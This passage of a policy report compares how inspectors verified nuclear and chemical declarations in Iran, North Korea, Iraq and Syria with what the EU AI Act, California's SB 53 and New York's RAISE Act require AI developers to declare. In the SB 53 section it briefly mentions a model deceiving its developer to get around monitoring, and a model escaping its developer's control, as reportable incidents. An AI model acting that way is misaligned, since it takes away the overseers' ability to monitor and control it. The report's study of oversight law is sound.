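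In its *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General*, Iran rejected the assessment, arguing that there was no evidence of diversion to military purposes and no credible evidence that the remaining questions posed any proliferation risk. It also cited the IAEA's final assessment of Iran's past activities, issued in 2015, but that assessment could not have taken the samples into account because inspectors collected them after 2015. The IAEA did not need to prove a military purpose to show that Iran had left nuclear material out of its declarations.

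Iran's position is stronger on what the particles reveal about the present. They don't show how much uranium the old programme used or where it went. Grossi acknowledged that the agency could not determine whether the material was still outside safeguards.

### Losing track of the enriched uranium

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear facilities on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors.

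Until then, the agency had good information about Iran's declared uranium. Inspectors can rely on their earlier measurement of a container as long as seals and cameras show that nobody has disturbed it. The IAEA calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". Once the record breaks, inspectors have to find and measure the material again.

The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that the agency lost track of Iran's centrifuge production after Iran removed IAEA monitoring equipment. Inspectors could still count the centrifuges in declared plants, but they did not know how many others Iran had made.

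After the attacks, inspectors also lost track of the uranium. In *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% on 13 June. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this, and the agency estimated the rest from operating records and other information. The stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, which is more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA aims to check such material every month.

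Even if inspectors return, they may not fully restore the record. Suppose they find and measure 399 kg. The missing 42 kg would contain about one significant quantity. It might be under rubble, it might have escaped from a damaged container, or someone might have taken it. Inspectors can estimate measurement error, but nobody knows how much uranium to expect a bombing to destroy.

Inspections partly resumed in late 2025. Iran and the IAEA agreed on procedures in September. By mid-November, inspectors had visited the three facilities at the Bushehr nuclear power plant and four in Tehran, none of which the attacks had affected. Iran did not let them into any of the bombed facilities or provide the required report on the uranium there.

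The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that the new war also damaged nuclear facilities. On 7 September Grossi told the board that the agency had been "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities" at Iran's declared facilities. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA's Grossi* (2026) quotes him as saying that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge of the enriched uranium more than a year earlier. Inspectors visited Bushehr later that month, but its reactor uses Russian fuel enriched to only 4.5%, so they learned little about the uranium that concerned them most.

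Iran says it will resume full cooperation when conditions allow. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran told the IAEA in November that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening its nuclear facilities. Iran also worries that what inspectors learn will not stay confidential, which is understandable because a precise account of where the uranium is would help anyone planning to bomb it. But the IAEA maintains that Iran cannot suspend the safeguards agreement under any circumstances. Meanwhile, the agency has no basis for saying where the uranium is now.

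### The plant at Isfahan

Iran has also declared an enrichment plant that no inspector has seen. It told the IAEA about the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day. They cancelled the visit when the attacks began that morning.

On 13 November 2026 the IAEA told its members that it was "increasingly concerned" about the Iranian enrichment plant. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) adds that Iran had not shown the agency the design plans. The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) describes the plant as underground, and diplomats have told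 Reuters that they believe it is in a tunnel network at Isfahan, though no inspector has confirmed this.

The IAEA might have known much more if Iran had followed the newer reporting rule, which requires a state to provide design information as soon as it decides to build a plant. Iran stopped applying that rule in February 2021 and went back to the 180-day rule that had applied to Iraq. The IAEA says Iran had no right to do this on its own.

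The Isfahan plant is especially worrying given the missing records. Uranium enriched to 60% needs comparatively little further work to reach the 90% typical of weapons, and the IAEA does not know where Iran's 60% stock is, how many spare centrifuges Iran has, or whether the plant can operate. These gaps do not show that Iran is making weapons-grade uranium, but inspectors currently have little chance of noticing if it is.

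### Programmes that leave no mismatch

North Korea's account failed because too many details had to agree. The age of the plutonium had to fit the date of the declared work, the plutonium had to match the waste, and both had to match the reactor's operating history. A government that changes one part of such an account usually has to change several others, and it may not know what inspectors can measure. North Korea had probably underestimated how much a laboratory could learn from a wipe of a glove box. Proposals for accounting for AI chips similarly compare the work a developer declares with the work its chips could have done.

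But these comparisons work only if the hidden work is linked to something inspectors can sample. A government could use uranium from an undeclared mine, enrich it in an undeclared plant and keep the staff and equipment away from its declared sites. Its declared reactors and fuel would then produce the measurements inspectors expected.

Suppose that 20 of 100 countries have a hidden programme. Ten of these programmes use declared material or buildings, and the other ten are wholly separate. A consistency check that catches 90% of the linked programmes would expose nine. Of the 91 countries with a clean result, 11, or about 12%, would still be hiding a programme. Even if better laboratories made the check perfect, that share would only fall to about 11%, because ten of the remaining 90 countries would still have a separate programme.

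Few programmes are completely separate. Staff move between sites, equipment often comes from the same suppliers, and particles can travel on shoes and tools. But inspectors can't count on finding such a link. The uranium particles at Turquzabad were strong evidence, yet inspectors first needed a reason to go there.

North Korea later began enriching uranium, and in June 2025 Grossi called its undeclared enrichment plants at Kangson and Yongbyon a serious concern. Tests on plutonium from the Radiochemical Laboratory, however precise, could not have revealed a centrifuge plant elsewhere. The IAEA no longer has inspectors in the country, so it watches from a distance. It was monitoring a new building at Yongbyon because its size and features resembled those of the Kangson plant.

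## Iraq and Syria: searching for undeclared chemical and biological weapons

Chemical and biological weapons programmes often leave more ambiguous evidence than nuclear programmes. A particle of highly enriched uranium is hard to explain in a country that says it has never enriched uranium. But hospitals routinely grow bacteria to diagnose infections, and factories use some of the ingredients of chemical weapons to make ordinary products. Inspectors therefore often have to argue from quantities, comparing how much of something a country bought with how much it could plausibly have used.

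In 1995, United Nations inspectors used gaps in Iraq's accounts to expose a biological weapons programme. In 2003, governments wrongly took gaps in Iraq's accounts as evidence of hidden stocks. In Syria, inspectors reported gaps for a decade, and the country did have hidden weapons.

### Iraq's growth medium

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to declare and give up its chemical and biological weapons. It created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check that Iraq complied, with the right to go anywhere in the country. Iraq declared a large chemical arsenal, and UNSCOM later supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agents. But Iraq said it had no biological weapons, and later in 1991 admitted only to some military research.

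By early 1995 UNSCOM had evidence from foreign suppliers that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria, most of it in 1988. Iraq said the medium was for hospitals. UNSCOM found that Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, so 39 tonnes would have lasted them almost 200 years, but growth medium keeps for only a few years. The packaging was also wrong for hospitals, which buy medium in packs of up to a kilogram because it spoils once opened. These shipments came in drums of 25 to 100 kg.

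Iraq could not account for about 17 of the 39 tonnes of medium. It said it had sent the missing medium to provincial hospitals and that rioters had destroyed it there in 1991.

UNSCOM did not need precise figures to make this argument, because the imports would have lasted about 40 years even if hospitals had used five times as much medium as UNSCOM estimated. The import figures were hard for Iraq to dispute because they came from the sellers. But UNSCOM could not tell from the calculation what Iraq had made with the medium or whether it still had any of the product. In April 1995 UNSCOM told the Security Council only that there was a high risk that Iraq had used the medium to produce biological agents.

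On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax bacteria and botulinum toxin, a nerve poison made by another bacterium, but it still denied putting either into weapons. It had done much of this work at Al Hakam, a plant south-west of Baghdad that UNSCOM had been visiting since 1991. Iraq had told the inspectors that the plant made animal feed.

Five weeks later Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq expected him to talk, and within days it admitted that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. It also led inspectors to a chicken farm, where they found boxes of weapons documents totalling more than half a million pages.

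In 2002 US Vice President Dick Cheney cited Kamel's case to argue that defectors had often revealed more than inspectors. The defection did lead to the disclosure of the filled weapons and the documents, but the inspectors' work had already led Iraq to admit making the agents. Kamel also told UN officials that he had ordered the destruction of all Iraq's chemical and biological weapons in 1991. That statement became public only in early 2003.

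### How secret destruction looked like concealment

Kamel's statement was largely true. In the summer of 1991 Iraq had secretly destroyed most of the weapons it was hiding from UNSCOM, along with many of the records, to remove evidence that it had ever had them. In 1992 it admitted destroying chemical weapons and missiles this way, but it did not admit destroying biological weapons until 1995. By then it could not prove how much it had destroyed.

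UNSCOM and its successor from 1999, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), tried to balance the account:

unaccounted for = produced or imported − used − shown to have been destroyed.

This resembles the IAEA's nuclear accountancy, but the inspectors had no reliable figure for the opening stock, and Iraq had used many of the weapons in its war with Iran in the 1980s. Iraq declared that it had used 19,500 chemical bombs, but an Iraqi air force document indicated that it had dropped 13,000 between 1983 and 1988. The 6,500 bombs unaccounted for would have held about 1,000 tonnes of agent. Iraq could have hidden them, or the air force document could have been incomplete.

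Iraq declared that it had made 8,500 litres of anthrax and poured it all away in 1991. Inspectors could detect anthrax at a dump site, but they doubted that soil samples could establish how much Iraq had poured there. They also calculated that Iraq had imported enough growth medium to make about three times the declared amount. That figure was an upper limit, because some of the medium might have spoiled or gone unused.

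Fear of Saddam made these gaps harder to close. After the 2003 invasion, Iraqi scientists told American investigators that they had dumped some anthrax near one of his palaces in 1991 and had not told the UN because they were afraid of how he would react.

Iraq's records would have had gaps whether it had kept its weapons or secretly destroyed them. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 95% of governments that kept such weapons would have serious gaps in their records, as would 90% of those that secretly destroyed them. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that Iraq had kept its weapons should raise that to only 51% after seeing the gaps.

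The growth medium was much stronger evidence because the innocent explanation fitted it badly. If half of countries with a biological weapons programme would place such an order, but only 1% of those without one would, the order should raise the estimated probability of a programme from 20% to about 93%.

### What inspectors claimed in 2003

UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and no UN inspectors searched for chemical or biological weapons there until UNMOVIC's teams arrived in November 2002. Before leaving in March 2003, those teams carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which inspectors had never visited before. They found some empty chemical warheads and missiles that exceeded the permitted range, but no stocks of chemical or biological weapons and no sign that Iraq was making them.

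In February 2003 Hans Blix, by then the head of UNMOVIC, told the Security Council that "one must not jump to the conclusion" that the 1,000 tonnes of missing chemical agent existed, but that he could not exclude the possibility. Governments were less careful. An American intelligence estimate in October 2002 stated that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons". Nine days before Blix spoke, Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, told the council that Iraq had, by a "conservative estimate", between 100 and 500 tons of chemical agent.

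Besides the gaps, the governments had satellite photographs, intercepted conversations and informants, but analysts tended to interpret these on the assumption that the weapons existed. An American presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the country's intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons.

The inspectors were also partly wrong. In March 2003 UNMOVIC wrote of a "strong presumption" that Iraq had not destroyed about 10,000 litres of anthrax, which might still exist. It had good reason to think Iraq had lied about its past production, but much less evidence that any of the anthrax remained.

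The Security Council's rules also made the dispute harder to settle because they required Iraq to show that it had disarmed. A government could correctly argue that Iraq had not met this obligation, but Iraq's failure to prove that it had destroyed the weapons did not establish that it still had them.

After the invasion, the United States sent the Iraq Survey Group, with more than 1,000 staff, to look for the weapons. The group could go almost anywhere, question imprisoned officials and read captured documents. In 2004 it reported that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, and it found no credible signs of renewed production. It judged that Iraq had probably destroyed its biological agents too, but could not fully document this. It also concluded that Saddam wanted to be able to resume some of this work once sanctions ended.

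The group found a few dozen old chemical munitions, and American troops found thousands more over the following years. Nearly all were corroded and dated from before 1991, and nobody has shown that the government was keeping them as a usable stockpile. Iraq's declaration was therefore still incomplete in 2003, but the undeclared munitions were not the arsenal that governments had described.

### Syria's declaration

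In August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans chemical weapons, the next month. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the treaty, sent inspectors within weeks.

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, 1,230 unfilled munitions, and 41 facilities at 23 sites. Inspectors reached 21 of the sites in October 2013, but fighting kept them away from the other two. At one, near Aleppo, Syrian staff took pictures with a sealed camera that recorded its location, and the OPCW accepted the pictures as proof that the site was abandoned.

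According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria eventually declared. Ships carried the declared chemicals out of the country in 2014, and other states destroyed all of them.

The OPCW set up a team in 2014 to examine what Syria might have left out of its chemical weapons declaration. The Syrian Network for Human Rights notes that Syria had amended the declaration 20 times by October 2024. The additions included a plant for making ricin, a poison from castor beans. The team raised 26 issues, of which 7 are resolved. The other 19 involve potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions.

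Inspectors also found traces of nerve agents at places where Syria's account could not explain them. In April 2017, three years after the declared chemicals had left the country, a sarin attack killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. A joint UN and OPCW investigation held the government responsible, partly because impurities in the sarin matched a chemical from Syria's stockpile. Syria denied responsibility, and Russia rejected the findings. If the investigators were right, Syria had either kept some of its stock or made more.

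Inspectors also lost declared evidence. In 2021, Syria reported that an air strike had destroyed two chlorine cylinders linked to a 2018 attack in Douma. The OPCW had told Syria not to move the cylinders, but the strike hit a site about 60 km from where inspectors had last seen them.

Year after year, the OPCW reported that it could not consider Syria's declaration accurate and complete. It was right, but it did not know where the undeclared weapons were, and Syria did not help it find them.

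### What the OPCW has found since December 2024

Rebels overthrew Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, in December 2024, and the new government invited the OPCW to investigate. The OPCW's May 2026 report lists 26 declared locations and more than 100 others that may have been involved in chemical weapons work. Many of these are only leads, and some may turn out to be irrelevant.

The inspectors began visiting in March 2025. By January 2026 they had been to 19 locations, four of them already declared, according to Global Issues' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (2026). By late May they had been to more than 20, and the OPCW had concluded that Syria might have to declare at least four of them. At one location inspectors had sampled decaying, buried barrels, and laboratories found two chemical warfare agents.

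In May 2026 a team visited several high-priority sites in central Syria and near the northern coast. It found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons programme recovered*, on the website of the radio station Hit 96.7, reports more than 70 munitions. *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability* (Hammoud, 2026), from Syria's state news agency, reports that the bombs were of the type used at Khan Shaykhun and the rockets of the type used in Ghouta.

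Syria then corrected its declaration. Reuters' *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026) lists the additions as a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage facilities. Eyon's *Al-Shaibani* (2026) quotes the foreign minister as saying that Assad's government had concealed the storage facilities. But the UN's disarmament chief said Syria was keeping the newly found items there, so the facilities may not have been secret depots before 2024.

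In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, the first declared chemical weapons destroyed in Syria under OPCW supervision since 2014. The bombs were empty, so destroying them did not show what had happened to any undeclared agent. The search continues. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that in early November a team identified what it believes to be equipment for producing or using chemical weapons.

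Inspectors had visited at most about a fifth of the additional locations by late May. They went first to those that looked most promising, so they will probably find less per visit at the rest. Still, nobody can yet say how large the hidden programme was.

The United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons* reports that Russia, an ally of Assad, told the Security Council in June that the OPCW was assigning blame without adequate investigation. Russia is right that inspectors must establish who made and stored each item, especially as the sites have changed hands. Syria's new government also has an interest in blaming the old one. But the OPCW had reported evidence of omissions for ten years before that government took power, and an OPCW team helped to find the weapons.

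### Challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows any member that suspects another of violating the treaty to demand a challenge inspection of any place in that member's territory, declared or not. The accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty's scope.

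The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. It must then take them to the edge of the site within 36 hours. The two sides can argue about the boundary, but the inspectors must be allowed inside no later than 108 hours after they arrive in the country. Even with the shortest notice, the state could have five days to prepare. To make it harder to remove evidence, the state must start recording vehicles leaving the site no later than 12 hours after the team arrives, and inspectors can later watch the exits themselves.

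Under a procedure called managed access, the state can cover equipment, put away papers and limit which rooms the inspectors enter if it needs to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it is protecting does not involve a treaty violation. The inspection lasts up to 84 hours unless both sides agree to extend it.

No state has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. A government that requests one publicly accuses another of breaking the treaty, and the accused state may respond with a request of its own. The accuser also has to name a place, which may expose an informant or reveal what its satellites can see. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the accused state has moved the evidence, that state can present the result as proof of innocence. Many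 governments prefer to ask questions privately, which the treaty also allows.

The threat of a challenge inspection may deter cheating even if nobody carries one out, as supporters argue, but the deterrent probably weakens each time governments make a serious accusation without requesting an inspection.

In Syria, governments had another reason not to make a formal challenge, which was that they could pass on a suspicion without one. In 2013 the Executive Council gave inspectors special powers there, including the right to inspect other sites that any member identified as part of the programme, unless the director-general thought the inspection unwarranted. To use these powers, inspectors still had to know where to look and be able to get there safely. The OPCW (2025) notes that the inspected state is responsible for ensuring safe access to suspected sites, and Syria was at war for most of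 the decade.

A challenge inspection would have been most useful to a government with good intelligence about a particular building, but it could not have replaced a search for unknown sites. The treaty banning biological weapons offers even less, since it has no inspectorate and no routine inspections. The growth-medium investigation was possible only because the Security Council had given UNSCOM exceptional powers after a war.

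### Whether inspectors could have known

UNSCOM had enough evidence in 1995 to conclude that Iraq had probably run a biological weapons programme, and it said so before Iraq confessed. To learn that Iraq had also filled bombs with biological agents, it needed documents, physical remains or someone who had worked on the bombs.

In 2003 inspectors could not have proved that Iraq had no banned weapons, but they could have justified less suspicion than most governments had. The United States and others had told UNMOVIC about suspected sites, and its teams found no banned weapons at those they checked. This was evidence against both the intelligence and the existence of the weapons. An important informant, code-named Curveball, had told German intelligence that trucks serving as mobile biological laboratories drove through a building near Baghdad. UNMOVIC visited the building in February 2003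 and found a wall where the trucks were supposed to pass. Curveball later admitted that he had made the story up.

More time would also have helped. In early 2003 Iraq was digging up the remains of biological bombs it said it had destroyed in 1991, and inspectors were counting the fragments. Blix told the Security Council on 7 March that the remaining disarmament tasks would take "months", not years. The inspectors probably still could not have accounted for all the anthrax, but they could have kept checking whether Iraq was making more.

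The OPCW had better evidence in Syria than UNMOVIC had in Iraq, because some of it, such as a sarin attack in 2017, concerned what Syria had done after it made its declaration. In 1998, an American laboratory reported traces of the nerve agent VX on Iraqi warhead fragments. The result suggested that Iraq had lied about its work before 1991, but the fragments came from warheads Iraq had already destroyed. Inspectors in both countries described declarations they could not confirm, and readers of their reports needed to know whether the evidence pointed to a present stock or only to past deception.

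Even so, the OPCW could not have worked out the size or location of Syria's hidden stocks from outside. It has learned about them since 2024 mainly because officials opened sites, former weapons experts gave interviews and Syria handed over its archives. Syria had provided around 100,000 documents by October 2026 (Jeles, 2026, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*). Investigators in Iraq also needed captured documents and information from people who had worked on the weapons programmes to settle most of their questions.

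Syria may never be able to give a complete account of its chemical weapons. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) quotes Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, as doubting that a "100-percent accurate declaration" is possible. Assad's government hid or destroyed some of its files. Israel bombed chemical weapons sites after Assad fell, and 75 undeclared cylinders have since disappeared from a location near Aleppo that Syria had reported to the OPCW. If the archives show that Syria made more weapons than inspectors can find, some of the missing weapons may have been used in the war, destroyed in an air strike or stolen. Inspectors would need evidence beyond the gap before concluding that anyone was still hiding them.

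## What the law requires AI developers to declare

A country that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention must list its weapons, its chemicals and the plants that made them. Three recent laws require something similar, though much less detailed, from the companies that develop the most powerful AI models. They are the European Union's AI Act, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

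All three rely mainly on the developer's own account. They differ in what a developer must disclose about a model that only its own staff use, and in what officials can do if they doubt the account.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, and applies to any company that places one on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The strictest duties apply to models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The 100-billion-weight model in the earlier example would be just below this threshold.

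Article 52 of the Act, as published by the European Commission, requires a company to notify the Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies usually know in advance because they reserve chips well before a large training run, and Recital 112 gives this as a reason for the early deadline. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the notification must include the estimated FLOP and the method of calculation.

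The company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk if it is as capable as the most advanced models, and it can do the same for a model that it discovers without having been notified.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must keep technical documentation on a model's design, training, data, computing and energy use. The Commission's AI Office sees this documentation only on request. For models with systemic risk, developers must also test for dangers and report serious incidents without undue delay.

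Companies can show that they meet these duties by following a code of practice. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model before releasing it. The report must describe how the company has used the model, including any use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models, and how it intends to develop the model further over the next six months (quoted in Pistillo, 2025, *Internal deployment in the AI Act*). The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it, but a company that does not follow it has to show compliance another way.

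The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) describes amendments in force since 27 July 2026, which mainly delayed separate rules for high-risk uses of AI.

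### Does the AI Act cover internal models?

The duties for general-purpose models apply once a company places a model on the market, and it is unclear whether this can include a model that only its developer's staff use. Under the Commission's guidelines, it does if the company uses the model for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A company that ran its customer support on an unreleased model might therefore have to notify the Commission. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

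Pistillo makes a broader argument. The Act also covers AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use in the Union". Companies rarely use a bare model internally; they connect it to software tools and company files, which makes it part of a system. Under another recital, once a company puts such a system into service, the model inside it counts as placed on the market.

There are two main objections to treating internal use of a model as placing it on the market. First, few people would ordinarily say that a company had placed something on the market by giving it to its own staff. Second, the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. A company could argue that one of these exclusions covers a model used only to help design better models.

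A recital also exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. However, under the European Commission's interpretation in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

The broader reading fits the Act's purpose better, because a dangerous model can cause harm before its release. But a company with a research-only model would have a serious argument for not declaring it. The company would also be the first to decide whether the Act applied, and if it decided the Act didn't apply, the Commission would receive nothing to review.

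The uncertainty is smaller if the company plans to release the model in Europe. The Commission considers that a model's life begins with its main training run, and the two-week deadline can pass long before release. So the duty to declare a training run may depend on the company's plans for the model, which outsiders cannot observe.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), in AGORA's archive of AI laws, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP. A model with a trillion weights would reach that threshold after training on about 17 trillion word fragments. The total includes later training, so a model that took 8 × 10^25 FLOP at first would exceed the threshold if the developer used another 3 × 10^25 to improve it.

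Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. This is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only incidents in which a model helps to create a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

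When a large developer deploys a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. This duty does not apply to models used only internally, because the law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party.

A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late amendments made them confidential.

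The law does not require the summary to include each model's name, its FLOP or the date its training finished. A developer that has not assessed a model has no assessment to summarise. The developer might then be breaking its own framework, which must explain how it reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to use a model "extensively internally". But the developer decides what counts as extensive.

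Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, including incidents with internal models. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. An incident can qualify even if no one is hurt. For example, developers must report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

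### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments replaced much of the Act with text from California's law, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports. The Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

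Large developers will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. They must send it the same kind of summary about internal use every three months, unless the office agrees to another schedule. They will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts, not its models. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed.

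New York's office can write rules that add reporting requirements later. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that California's agency has no such broad power. A rule requiring developers to list every model above 10^26 FLOP, including unreleased ones, would fill the largest gap in the law.

The two state laws may not last. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", and DWT expects these two could be prime targets. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. That would take an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that the administration was still pressing for a federal law to replace state ones in mid-2026.

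### One internal model under three laws

Suppose a Californian company with $20 billion in annual revenue has offices in New York and Dublin. On 1 March 2027 it starts a 90-day training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP. At a steady rate, the run passes the European threshold after three days and the American one after 30. From June to November, staff in all three offices use the model for programming and research. On 1 December the company releases it worldwide.

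The company has trained frontier models before, so it has already published its framework and filed its statement in New York. It has also signed the EU's code of practice.

| | EU AI Office | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, March to May | Notification with estimated FLOP, by mid-March or earlier | Nothing about this model | Nothing about this model |
| Internal use, June to November | Serious incidents, and documents if it asks | Summary of any risk assessment, normally every three months; critical incidents within 15 days | Summary of any risk assessment, normally every three months; critical incidents within 72 hours |
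| Release, 1 December | Report on the model, including its past internal use | Public summary of risk assessments | Public summary of risk assessments |
| If the company never plans a release | Possibly nothing | Internal-use summaries and critical incidents only | Internal-use summaries and critical incidents only |

The AI Office would know about the model more than eight months before its release. If the company assessed the risks of internal use in June, the two states would normally receive a summary by about the end of August. If the company had told California that it would report every six months, California might not receive the summary until the end of November. Even then, the company could use the summary to discuss its internal models in general without revealing that it had a new one.

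If a developer does not plan to release a model, California and New York would still receive their summaries, but the EU might receive nothing.

### How officials could find an omission

Once the Commission knows about a model, Article 91 of the AI Act allows it to demand documents and any other information it needs to judge whether the company is complying. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows it to test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

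*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) says the European Commission can request a model's weights and source code, access to the computers that host it, and the same access that the company's employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would record what the testers do. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence of a breach.

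Article 92 concerns a particular model, so somebody has to identify that model first. The Act provides for a panel of scientific experts who can alert the Commission to a model, but they would also need a source of information.

Article 91 may be more useful for finding omissions. Once a company has one model on the European market, the Commission could probably ask it to list all its training runs above 10^25 FLOP and to supply the supporting computing records. The company might argue that the Act doesn't cover its research models. If it answered but left something out, the Commission could fine it.

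Neither article gives officials a right to enter a company's premises. Officials can obtain access to the computers hosting a model they have named, but they cannot enter a data centre to look for other models. The IAEA has wider physical access in countries with an Additional Protocol.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act give the states no power to test a model, inspect computing records or enter a building. Each state's attorney general could probably subpoena records if they suspected a breach, but routine reports would give them little reason to suspect one. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that New York's original bill required outside audits and that lawmakers dropped the requirement. Developers may still invite outside reviewers, and both states require developers to disclose how much those reviewers were involved in assessing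 a released model.

California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027 whether to update the state's definition of a frontier model. In doing so, it must consider whether anyone other than the developer could verify that a model meets the definition.

### Protection for employees who report

An employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a declaration is incomplete. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate.

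Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway.

These protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who ran the computers for an undeclared model might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would still protect an engineer who reported a breach of SB 53, but it less clearly covers someone who fears a danger that involves no breach of the law. The late amendments also removed contractors from the new protections.

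The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so staff in New York would have to rely on the state's general labour law. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors as well as employees, but it may be of little help to somebody working in San Francisco, where an American developer is more likely to train its models.

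### Penalties and a dispute over a published framework

Both state laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. New York can fine one up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company that omits its New York disclosure statement or leaves false information in it can owe another $1,000 a day. The prohibition also applies to smaller frontier developers, but neither law sets a fine for them if they violate it.

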